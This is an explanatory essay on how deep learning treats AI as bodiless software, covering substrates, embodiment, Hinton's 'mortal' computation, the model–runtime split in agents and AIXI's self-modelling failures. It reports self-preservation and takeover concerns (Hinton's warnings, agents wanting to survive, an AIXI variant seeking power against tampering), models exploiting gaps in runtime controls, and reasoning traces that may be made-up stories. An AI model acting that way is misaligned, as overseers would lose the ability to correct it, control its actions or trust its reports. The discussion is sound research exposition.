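# Deep learning treated as bodiless computation, and the long-term risks this is said to create

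## What does it mean to say that AI is treated as bodiless?

Deep learning is the technique behind chatbots, image generators and most other AI systems in wide use. Its practitioners usually describe what they build as software, meaning a program that they can copy to another computer and run there with the same result. They rarely mention the computer itself, with its chips, power supply and cooling. Some researchers think this habit is a mistake, and that it will do more harm as AI systems act on the world, and on their own hardware, with less human upkeep. Others think the habit is harmless, or even that it makes AI safer. The dispute is hard to follow partly because "body" has several meanings in it, of which a robot's arms and legs are only the most obvious.

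### A chatbot's answer, from keyboard to chip

When someone types a question into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the text travels over the internet to a data centre, a building full of networked servers. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with numbers. The servers multiply and add these numbers with a huge store of other numbers, the weights, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. A program drops the least likely candidates, picks one of the rest at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The data centre sends the chosen tokens back to the person as the text of the answer.

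All of this happens on particular chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of faults in its service in August and September 2025, describes models too large for one chip, which engineers split across tens of chips or more. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units, and each kind needs its own adjustments. On Google's chips, the model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, while part of the chip works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, a program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may switch some steps from one format to the other to save time. Anthropic aims to give the same quality of answer on every platform, so users should notice none of these differences.

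Someone who asks an AI model a question thinks about the words, while the researchers who design the model think about the network's structure, the training data and the weights. Other engineers work on the chips, number formats and compilers, largely so that everyone else can ignore them. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, an overview of a research programme on AI safety, calls the ignored part the substrate, "that level of abstraction that you don't think about". Substrates nest inside one another. Weights are numbers that are useful only inside an architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations that uses them, and the architecture in turn needs an operating system and chips. Tools such as CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors, hide those lower layers.

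### Networks, weights and agents

A neural network consists of many small calculating units. Engineers call them neurons, after a loose resemblance to brain cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more learned number, and f is a fixed rule, such as "replace any negative sum with zero". The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The learning is called "deep" because there are many layers. In a network for images, early layers may pick out edges and later ones faces.

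Developers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. They feed the network examples, measure how far its output falls short, and use an algorithm that shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in further rounds, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Using the finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a conversation with a chatbot does not change them.

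A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To make a product, developers surround it with a runtime, which is ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, stores its memory, runs its tools and controls when it stops. With the right runtime, the system becomes an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can create files, act on websites or pass tasks to other agents.

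The formula above has no term for any property of the chip, such as its temperature, its age or the voltage across it, and neither does the standard mathematics of training. Policy writing uses similar language. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI systems as "software programmes", and the hardware enters mainly as "compute", a resource that developers buy and often measure by the number of calculations it performs. This way of talking is sensible for most purposes, but it is also a fair example of what the critics mean when they say that AI is treated as bodiless.

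### The same computation on different machines

The habit has a philosophical basis in multiple realisability, the idea that different physical machines can carry out the same computation. Hilary Putnam introduced a version of the idea about mental states to the philosophy of mind in 1967. He argued that pain is unlikely to be identical with any one kind of brain state, because mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* includes electronic states in a suitably programmed digital computer among the things that might realise a mental state. Many of these arguments used software as their model. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of the command "copy", which different computers execute through different physical processes.

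The idea that different kinds of brain tissue can perform the same function is less secure than it once looked. Polger describes experiments that redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the brain region that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see to some extent, which seemed to support the idea. Sceptics replied that these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that the rewired region had grown some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex.

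Multiple realisability is better supported for digital computers, but there it means only that many machines can carry out a given computation. It does not establish that a particular machine does so exactly, or that it will continue to do so if a component fails or the program gains the power to alter the machine. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett uses the term "computational dualism" for the habit of going further and treating software as a mind that exists apart from the hardware interpreting it.

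### What "having a body" can mean

Engineers usually call an AI embodied if it controls a robot or at least has some visible form. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) follows this usage, counting robots, wearable devices and on-screen avatars but not agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies a similar test to large language models and classes them as disembodied, because they take in and put out symbols and depend on human description for their contact with the physical world. That description fits a plain chatbot better than an agent with a camera feed or software tools. Robots that run on language models are a partial exception to the label.

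An AI can influence the world without a robot body. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such a body as one channel among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. For example, an agent that can place orders or send instructions to a factory has physical effects.

A body can also be the machinery that runs the system. Brock (2024) points out in *Intelligence as Computation* that "nothing can be disembodied" in this sense, because a thought is a change in a biological network and a calculation is a change in finely etched circuitry. Brock concludes that "embodied intelligence" does not pick out any particular kind of intelligence, and sees a "shadow" of mind–body dualism in researchers who talk as if the brain, or the processor, were not physical. If every system has a body of this kind, the useful question is how much the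 condition of the machinery affects what the system does. A language model whose wording changes with the number format of its chip is somewhat more embodied than a pocket calculator, which gives the same sums warm or cold until it breaks.

Having a body also means being part of the world one acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Nothing that happens in the game can affect his brain. He is a dualistic agent, and the screen and controller form his agent–environment boundary. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, is also dualistic. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, is too small to hold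 a full model of her world, and can alter her own workings, for better or worse. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a person who drops an anvil on their own head. The anvil smashes the brain that receives signals instead of just sending it a pain signal.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A factory robot has an arm, but its control program may be unable to reach its own code. The operators of a coding agent in a data centre may let it edit the runtime that keeps it going, and this access would put the agent closer to Emmy's position than the robot is, even though it has no arm.

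### Why a robot may still not be embodied

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that having a body, even one that walks and talks, does not make a machine embodied. They are responding to a common argument that a robot can learn about cause and effect in a way that a passive program cannot, because it chooses its movements and so controls what data it receives. They reply that the difference is one of efficiency, since a program with a large enough record of the relevant events could learn the same relations, if perhaps more slowly. They add that the robot's freedom is limited because its designers chose its sensors, its motors and the rules that connect them. It cannot, for example, turn its light sensors into smoke detectors.

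Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that living things differ from machines because living things build and maintain the bodies they act with, and must keep doing so to survive. Being fragile is not enough, since a soufflé also collapses. An organism has to act against its own collapse. By contrast, programmers can make a phone issue increasingly urgent warnings as its battery drains, but if the owner ignores them, the phone will work just as well after a charge the next day. Engineers designed it that way, which makes it reliable. Beaulieu and Kriegman use the term "glamour muscles" for machines that copy the look and movement of living bodies but are formed and maintained by humans.

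The nearest thing to a counterexample in Beaulieu and Kriegman's paper is a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and directed energy to those whose output responded in some way to sound. The device developed vibration sensors that he had not designed. From cases like this, Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program unable to move through space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot. Hoffmann and Patni come from robotics and use a less demanding standard, but in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) they call robots that run on large AI models only "weakly embodied".

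Beaulieu and Kriegman are arguing about what "embodied" ought to mean, and a reader can reject their definition. Brock would say that every chip is embodied, while Beaulieu and Kriegman would say that hardly any machine is, yet they could agree on all the facts. Beaulieu and Kriegman's argument also raises the question of who maintains the machine, which is easy to miss when "embodied" means having a robot body. At present people replace the failed chips and pay for the electricity, so an AI system can run for years without its software taking account of either.

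### A description, a judgement and a forecast

The complaint that AI is treated as bodiless combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One meaning is descriptive, that engineering ignores the machine. The evidence comes from formal theories of agents, programming tools and what developers test before release. "Ignores" does not mean "neglects" here, since Anthropic says that any change to its infrastructure requires validation across all its hardware platforms. The purpose of that validation, though, is to keep differences between the machines from being noticeable.

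Another is the judgement that leaving the machine out does no harm with current tools. Researchers can settle much of this by running the same weights on different chips or in different number formats, comparing the outputs, and looking at the record of accidents. Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides, because the hardware and its compiler altered the text but people corrected the problem. In August 2025 a compiler fault sometimes caused the program that picks the next token to drop the most probable token. The company's routine evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, but its engineers traced the fault and withdrew the changes within three weeks.

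The forecast is that the same neglect will become dangerous as systems work for longer without supervision and gain access to the computers they run on. Nobody can measure this directly, so the evidence consists of theory about embedded agents, small experiments in which agents can interfere with their own code or reward, comparisons with living things, and trends in how much maintenance people leave to machines. This evidence is better at showing that harm could happen this way than at showing how likely it is.

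An engineer can therefore agree that AI is treated as bodiless but deny that this creates long-term risks. A critic can accept that today's chatbots are fine and still worry about their successors. Evidence about one sense of "body" also may not apply to another. For example, proof that a language model can be intelligent without a robot body would not show whether an agent could damage or rewrite the system that runs it.

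Researchers who see a growing danger expect safety methods that fit today's weights and architectures to fail once the layers underneath begin to change (*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*). Others think the missing body does not matter. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defends the robot version of this view, on which an intelligent system needs some connection to the world but no body. In *What, if not agency?*, Abram Demski describes a view that he attributes to the researcher Sahil and partly doubts. On this view, AI systems will for some time lack any real concern for their own hardware, which will make them poor at protecting themselves and therefore less of a threat.

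## Why do engineers separate the model from the machine?

Engineers separate software from hardware on purpose, even though doing so takes more electricity and components. The separation lets them replace a broken computer without losing the program, and it lets chip makers improve their products without forcing everyone to rewrite their code. In deep learning, it also lets many copies of a network learn at the same time and pool the results.

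### How a chip keeps small errors out

The voltage in a wire can take any value within a range, and it shifts a little with heat and interference. Digital circuits allow for this by treating a band of low voltages as 0 and a band of high voltages as 1, with a gap in between. Suppose a circuit counts anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1. A signal that starts at 1 volt and reaches the next switch at 0.85 volts still counts as a 1, and that switch sends out a fresh signal close to 1 volt. This correction happens at every step of a calculation, so small errors do not build up.

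An analogue circuit represents a number directly as a voltage, so an error of 0.15 volts looks the same as a real difference of 0.15 volts. If each of n stages adds an independent random error of typical size σ, the typical error at the end is σ√n, so a hundred stages give about ten times the error of one. In a digital chain, the error after a hundred stages is no larger than after one, unless a single disturbance is big enough to push a voltage across the gap between 0 and 1.

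Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, points out that this protection takes resources. A laptop gives the same results when its owner carries it into a warmer room, but only because engineers designed it to hold its voltages within their bands, partly with fans and other cooling. The two-band code also leaves most of the material's capacity unused. Chirimuuta compares it to signalling with a forearm. Two agreed positions convey one bit, while the exact angle could convey far more, though the viewer might misread it. Analogue computing can in principle use much less energy and fewer components, but engineers have accepted digital computing's greater use of both because it is more precise.

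Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1969 that a computer's behaviour reveals almost nothing about its physical parts except how fast they are. Chirimuuta quotes the passage, which includes the proviso "when it is operating properly!" Simon's description excludes hardware faults and overlooks the small rounding differences between chips.

### One machine for every program

Making a program portable requires machines general enough to run any program, as well as reliable 0s and 1s. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel each gave a mathematical definition of step-by-step calculation, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Turing's version was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains the other machine's rules. Modern computers similarly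 store programs in memory as numbers, like any other data.

The physicist Max Tegmark concludes from this that computation is "substrate independent" (quoted in Thagard, 2022, *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*). However, the mathematics assumes unlimited time and memory, which real machines lack. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, but Chirimuuta remarks that nobody could build one big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

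Layers of software also separate a researcher's code from the chip that runs it. To multiply two large grids of numbers, a researcher writes a single line in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework picks a routine that suits the installed chip, a compiler turns the routine into instructions, and a driver passes them to the device. When a new chip arrives, other engineers rewrite the lower layers, and the researcher's line stays the same. Layers like these let Anthropic run Claude on several makes of chip.

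Engineers are now extending this arrangement to equipment outside the computer. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes it as a driver layer that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device, whichever model the agents run on.

### Hinton's immortal and mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped introduce the standard method for training neural networks, argues that the separation gives digital AI a decisive advantage over brains. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls a digital model "immortal" because the same model can run on physically different machines. This requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. Without the separation, a system could learn to exploit the quirks of one low-power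 analogue device. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the learned knowledge dies with the device. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* adopts his term for systems whose software and hardware are "no longer distinctly and clearly separated".

Such knowledge is hard to copy because analogue chips differ, even when they come from the same production line. At the same setting, a component might multiply its input by 1.9 on one chip and by 2.2 on another. Training finds settings that suit the first chip's quirks, and the same settings would produce a different network on the second. The second chip could still learn by imitating the first one's outputs, but Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "slow and painful".

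Analogue hardware also makes learning harder. The standard training method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error through every layer to calculate how much each weight contributed. It therefore needs an accurate description of what each unit did, which a digital chip provides and an analogue chip with unmeasured quirks does not. Hinton has proposed an alternative called forward-forward, which avoids the backward calculation. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that it is less effective than backpropagation and describes two further obstacles to analogue networks: noise builds up in the circuits, and in designs that store their results digitally, the conversion takes up most of the chip's area and power. The paper tests units that output only 0 or 1, with an element of chance, and finds that they are about as accurate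 as units with continuous outputs, which makes two-valued signals useful even in the move towards analogue computing.

The possible energy saving is large. Chirimuuta cites an estimate of about 17 watts for the human brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because a cluster can serve many people at once.

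What the extra energy buys, in Hinton's view, is the ability to share. Thousands of copies of a network can each study different data and work out how they would change their weights. Every copy then makes the average change:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Here N is the number of copies and each Δ is the change that one copy's data suggests. If one of two copies would raise a weight by 0.02 and the other would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.005. This works because each weight does the same job in every copy. In an interview for On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton contrasted two computers that share a trillion weights with two people who have only language. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, in its summary of his 2025 lecture, puts the advantage at "millions of times". That figure is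 for how much information the machines can exchange, and they could learn much less from it.

Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* that he had always believed making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realised that digital systems "have this thing that's much better than our brains". In his 2023 abstract, he warns that digital AI may soon be much more intelligent than people, who would then be unlikely to stop it if it ever wanted to take control. He therefore regards making sure that it never wants to as the most urgent research question in AI. He was still discussing the risk of a takeover in May 2026, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026).

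Sharing is a good reason to expect digital systems to know more than any person, but Hinton needs a separate argument for why they would want control. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, report one version, in which AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people assign them. Sharing is also less automatic than the word "immortal" suggests. Developers arrange it during training, and it normally stops when training ends, because the weights then stay fixed.

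Hinton fears digital AI because separating the model from the machine works so well. Critics who complain that AI is treated as bodiless have almost the opposite worry, that designers rely on this separation too much, and both could be right.

### Inside a language-model agent

AI agents contain another separation, between two pieces of software: a trained model and the runtime around it. Tim Sainburg and Caleb Weinreb examine this separation in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), where they call the model the learned core. They name the cut after Descartes's division of mind from body, but say they are describing a design and making no claim about minds. The cut also differs from the agent–environment boundary, because the model and the runtime are both parts of the agent.

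Suppose someone asks an agent why a company's sales total for March looks wrong. The runtime builds a prompt from the request, a list of tools with instructions for calling them, and any notes from earlier steps. The model produces some reasoning and then a tool call in a fixed format, such as the name of a spreadsheet tool and the file to open. The runtime checks that the agent has permission to use the tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model reports an answer or the runtime reaches a limit.

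Everything that passes between the model and the runtime has to be text or similar symbols. If the runtime allows three attempts at a failing tool, the model has no access to that limit unless the runtime writes it into the prompt. The same is true of permissions, stopping rules and the format of the agent's memory. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes several such runtimes. Letta manages long-term memory, LangGraph saves checkpoints so that an agent can pause and resume, and OpenAI's Agents SDK has points for approving or cancelling an action.

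Sainburg and Weinreb contrast this with the brain, where signals about arousal, the state of the body and movement errors are continuously available to the circuits that choose actions. The biologist Johannes Jaeger draws a similar contrast with whole organisms, which he says are built to integrate the physical and the symbolic as fully as possible (*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, 2023).

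### What the text interface gives and takes away

Much of an agent's ability comes from human writing. Instructions, code and records of solved problems contain the results of other people's trial and error, so a model that learns from them does not have to repeat it all. Separating the model from the machine lets developers use this knowledge quickly. The model can write a program and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary computer, which does it more reliably. Because every action passes through the interface, developers can also log actions, limit how often they happen, confine them to a sealed-off test environment or block them without retraining the model.

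Small changes to the wrapper (the runtime and its prompt formats) can change what the agent does even when the task stays the same. Zhu and Cai give the example of SWE-agent, a coding system with commands and feedback designed for language models. Its developers found that the interface affected performance even with the same underlying model. This makes an agent harder to test for safety. A model may look weak because its tools are badly designed, and a minor repair to the runtime could then make it much more capable than its evaluators expected.

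Information also gets lost. A model's uncertainty about a plan affects the runtime only if it appears in the text, and designers have to know which variables matter before they can make room for them. The text can also mislead. Sainburg and Weinreb note that an agent's written reasoning, which looks like a record of how it reached a decision, may be a plausible story made up afterwards.

The agent may also be poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match its chance of success. A model can describe a repair fluently and still misjudge whether it can carry it out with the tools it has. Mistakes also add up over a long task. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without one. The real odds may be worse, because a mistake can lead the agent into situations unlike anything in its training.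 Further training on the agent's own actions helps, but Sainburg and Weinreb argue that it cannot remove the problem while so many of the controls remain outside the model.

### Three places to put control

Sainburg and Weinreb compare three ways to design AI systems, which differ in how much control sits outside the model. In one, "bounded services", people keep the power to act, and the AI plans, checks or forecasts for them. An example is Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Bounded services can still do harm by giving bad advice, by persuading people, or because their supervisors stop paying attention and approve whatever they suggest.

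"Cartesian agents" are today's usual design, with control divided between the model and the runtime. "Integrated agents" would learn much more of the control themselves, including when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from an error. Sainburg and Weinreb point to robot models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They expect integrated agents to cope better with disturbances but to be harder to build, and harder to audit because fewer important decisions would appear at the interface. Some researchers regard integration as the goal. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) argues that true agency requires a system to have its own internal structures for goals, decision-making and self-regulation.

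Sainburg and Weinreb expect control to move gradually from the runtime into the model unless someone works to prevent it. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding successful sequences of tool use, which can teach a model habits that the runtime used to enforce, such as when to retry. Companies may also sell the model and its runtime as a single product, which hides the boundary from customers. The runtime could still block particular actions, but its rules would determine less of how the agent chooses what to do. A model under strong pressure to succeed might also learn to exploit gaps in those rules.

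Sainburg and Weinreb support this forecast with examples of current training methods, but they do not measure how much control has moved so far. They accept that the pressure would ease if ordinary agents became reliable over long tasks and less sensitive to their wrappers. The outer layers are also growing, as Zhu and Cai show in their account of new standards for connecting models to tools and to one another. An agent could therefore gain more learned control and more external machinery at the same time.

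Even a fully integrated agent of this kind would not have to be mortal in Hinton's sense. Control would have moved from the runtime's code into the weights, but developers could still copy the weights to another machine.

### Does the energy bill refute portability?

Thagard, a philosopher, argues that substrate independence ignores energy. He reasons that real information processing depends on energy and energy depends on physical materials, so information processing depends on materials. He concedes that the argument is "not strictly deductive", because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. For example, a reading lamp depends on electricity, which depends on the power station's fuel, but the words on the page are the same whether the station burns coal or gas. Thagard therefore relies on particular cases, and he allows that in some of them a change of material may do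 no harm.

Thagard's cases show that materials greatly affect energy use. IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a brain-like design, has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. By contrast, he cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, as much as a nuclear power plant produces. Running such a network would be very expensive but possible.

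Thagard shows that energy use and speed can decide whether a system works at all, not just how efficiently it runs. An animal that recognises a predator too late gets eaten, however accurate its calculation, and a robot that computes the right step too late falls over. But the machine only has to be fast and energy-efficient enough for the task, and several different chips may meet that requirement. Thagard's argument gives no reason to think that a language model would give different answers because its chip used more power.

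Chirimuuta offers a more precise test. A system is practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for everything it is known to do, and if people could feasibly run that description on a fundamentally different material. Chirimuuta argues that the brain fails this test because it evolved under pressure to save energy, and processing information uses the least energy when it relies on whatever chemistry the cells already have. The more a system exploits the particular properties of its material, the fewer other materials can do the same job. Chirimuuta concludes that approximating what the brain does on digital hardware is not a feasible way to produce human-like general intelligence, including consciousness and understanding.

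The argument is weakest on how much of the brain's chemistry a copy would need. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about this, and cites a very simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well. Chirimuuta also leaves others to estimate the energy needed to simulate the chemistry. The conclusion covers only attempts to reproduce human intelligence, and does not rule out digital systems with an "alien" intelligence of their own.

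Chirimuuta agrees with the engineers that existing digital computers are practically medium independent, but adds in a footnote that deep learning is arguably an exception, since it is feasible only on specialised hardware. This dependence is much weaker than the brain's, because developers already move large models between competing chip designs.

The rising energy use of large networks gives engineers a reason to reconsider the separation, and Chirimuuta observes that it is reviving interest in brain-like hardware. Most of this hardware still uses conventional silicon, and much of it could run a copied model. Larger energy savings might require computing with the physical quirks of each device, and a company that moved its models onto such devices could no longer back up the weights or average them across copies. Hinton judged in 2023 that no known learning method for analogue hardware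 scales nearly as well as backpropagation, so for now the company would probably also end up with a worse model.

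## What goes wrong for an agent that leaves itself out of its picture of the world?

Engineers separate software from hardware for practical reasons and know the hardware is there, but some mathematical theories of intelligent agents leave it out entirely. The clearest case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, but its assumptions are precise enough for researchers to work out which mistakes follow from them. It doesn't follow that trained neural networks make the same mistakes.

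### How AIXI chooses an action

The theory describes a loop in which the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back a percept made up of an observation and a reward. For a chess program, the action would be a move, the observation would be the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

At step t, AIXI chooses the action aₜ that gives the highest value to this expression:

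Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) { (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) }

Here each a is an action, each e is a percept, each r is the reward inside that percept, and m is the last step that counts. Σ(eₜ) means "add up over every percept that could arrive at step t", and max(aₜ₊₁) means "assume the best available action at step t+1". The expression therefore covers every possible future, with AIXI making the best choice at each point. The last factor, ξ, is the weight that AIXI gives to a sequence of percepts if it takes a given sequence of actions:

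ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each ν is a computer program that represents a possible environment, and ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability that it would produce those percepts in response to those actions. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of that program. Simpler environments get more initial weight. For example, one that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. As the agent gains experience, programs that predicted it badly lose influence.

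AIXI is dualist because the row of "max" terms represents it as still being there at every later step, choosing by the same rule. A percept can change AIXI's evidence, but nothing in the environment can change how it calculates. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

AIXI also needs more computing power than any environment it considers could supply. It considers every environment that a program could generate, but no program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. AIXI's list of possible worlds therefore leaves out any world that contains AIXI. The list does include worlds with a machine that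 behaves almost like AIXI, but that machine is never the one making AIXI's choices.

### The anvil problem, with numbers

The standard illustration of the resulting mistake is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. An example shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left, and each step of work earns 1 point. A box next to the robot contains its processor. Dismantling the box for scrap takes one step and earns 10 points once.

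| Plan | Dualistic forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Work for 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Dismantle the box, then work for 99 steps | 10 + 99 = 109 | 10 |

The dualistic agent picks the second plan and loses 90 points. It may know a great deal about the box, including its wiring, but it wrongly expects to make 99 more choices when it will no longer exist to make them.

An agent that leaves itself out of its picture of the world can also fail to protect itself from damage that falls short of destruction. Nate Soares's *Failures of an embodied AIXI* discusses AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. One commenter on the post argues that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its own calculations, yet "wouldn't pay a penny" to keep a cosmic ray from altering them, because it would expect to make the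 same choices either way.

### Could it learn from near misses?

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself, according to Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who works with him. Hutter's reason is that people used to believe in immaterial souls and mostly avoided destroying their bodies.

This is partly right, because AIXI can represent a world in which no reward ever arrives after the box breaks, even though it cannot represent the idea that it is the machine in the box. Suppose the robot once loosened a cable in the box, and its arm stopped responding until an engineer fixed it. The robot could learn that the arm depends on the box without learning anything about itself. In the example, even a small probability of losing all later reward would be enough to make dismantling the box the worse choice. If that probability is p, the robot expects 10 +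 99 × (1 − p) points from dismantling the box, which is less than 100 when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

Critics answer that people rely on pain, rather than theories of the mind, to avoid injury. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know what a body is. Designers could give an agent a similar safeguard by fitting sensors that reduce its reward when something threatens its hardware. The agent could respond to these signals long before it understood them. But the designers, rather than the agent, would then be supplying the knowledge of where its body is.

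How quickly AIXI learns from near misses also depends on the programming language used to measure K(ν), because a world with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For plain prediction, the choice changes the guarantees only by a constant, but nobody has found a similar result for AIXI. Bennett makes this dependence on language central to his alternative formalism.

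Another reply is that critics blame dualism for a problem that every learner has. Some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that learns by trial and error cannot learn from those. If one of two doors leads to a pit with no way out, an agent that doesn't know which door is safe may fall in, however well it understands that it has a body. Many learning algorithms avoid the issue by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always recover from its past actions. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter contrast these algorithms with AIXI and its relatives, whose designers try to assume as little as possible about the environment.

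This reply works for a robot that has no idea what is in the box, since an embedded agent that didn't know might dismantle the box too. It works less well once that information is available. An embedded agent that learns the box holds its processor can conclude directly that it should protect the box, whereas AIXI has to discover each consequence as a separate regularity in its rewards.

### Death and tampering in AIXI's own terms

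Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AIXI's mathematics can already represent the agent's death. The programs in its list may stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the paper treats the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at that step, after which its reward is always zero.

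On this reading, whether the agent avoids death depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. In the example with the box, work earns 100 points in total, and dismantling the box earns 10 and then nothing, so an agent that foresees its death keeps working. If the designer subtracts 2 points from every reward, work earns −1 a step, or −100 in total, while dismantling the box earns 8 and then nothing, so the same agent destroys itself. The subtraction would make no difference to an agent that never dies, because it would lower every plan's total equally. Martin, Everitt and Hutter also proved that the longer the agent lives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive. That confidence would mislead a robot that will be destroyed by its first serious accident.

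Wyeth has proposed a change to AIXI that deals with tampering. If engineers put electrodes into the machine and force it to take some bad actions, the usual extension of AIXI treats those actions as if someone else had chosen them before AIXI took over. AIXI therefore learns nothing from them about how the world works. Wyeth's version instead works out what it would have chosen at each past step. If its camera shows its body doing something else, it can learn to predict that mismatch like any other fact about the world. After some harmless tampering, it could infer that events inside its computer interfere with its actions, and that an anvil dropped on the computer would do so permanently.

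Wyeth proved that this version copes with tampering as well as ordinary AIXI would if the tampering were part of the game, as long as the tampering follows a computable rule. The anvil conclusion is an informal argument built on that result. It assumes that engineers tamper gently before they give the machine powerful tools, that sensors show the agent its own actions, and that the agent can calculate its ideal past choices exactly. A real machine would only approximate those choices. Wyeth has been unable to rule out that such a machine, given more computing power, would treat its earlier, poorer choices as tampering and seek still more power to prevent it.

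### Connecting the world to the data

Rob Bensinger, who worked on these questions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the missing piece is what he calls a bridge hypothesis, a rule for which physical states go with which sensor readings. An agent needs this rule to test a theory of physics, because the theory describes things like particles or fields, while the agent's data consist of readings from its sensors.

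Suppose a robot's camera shows everything on its left in grey. Objects on that side may have lost their colour, which requires complicated physics but only a simple bridge between the physics and the robot's percepts, in which the camera shows things as they are. Or half of the sensor may have failed, which keeps the physics simple but complicates the bridge. Both explanations fit the data so far, but they predict different percepts when the robot turns round. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce percepts directly, with no division between physics and bridge. A program may contain something that works like a sensor, but nothing marks it as the agent's own.

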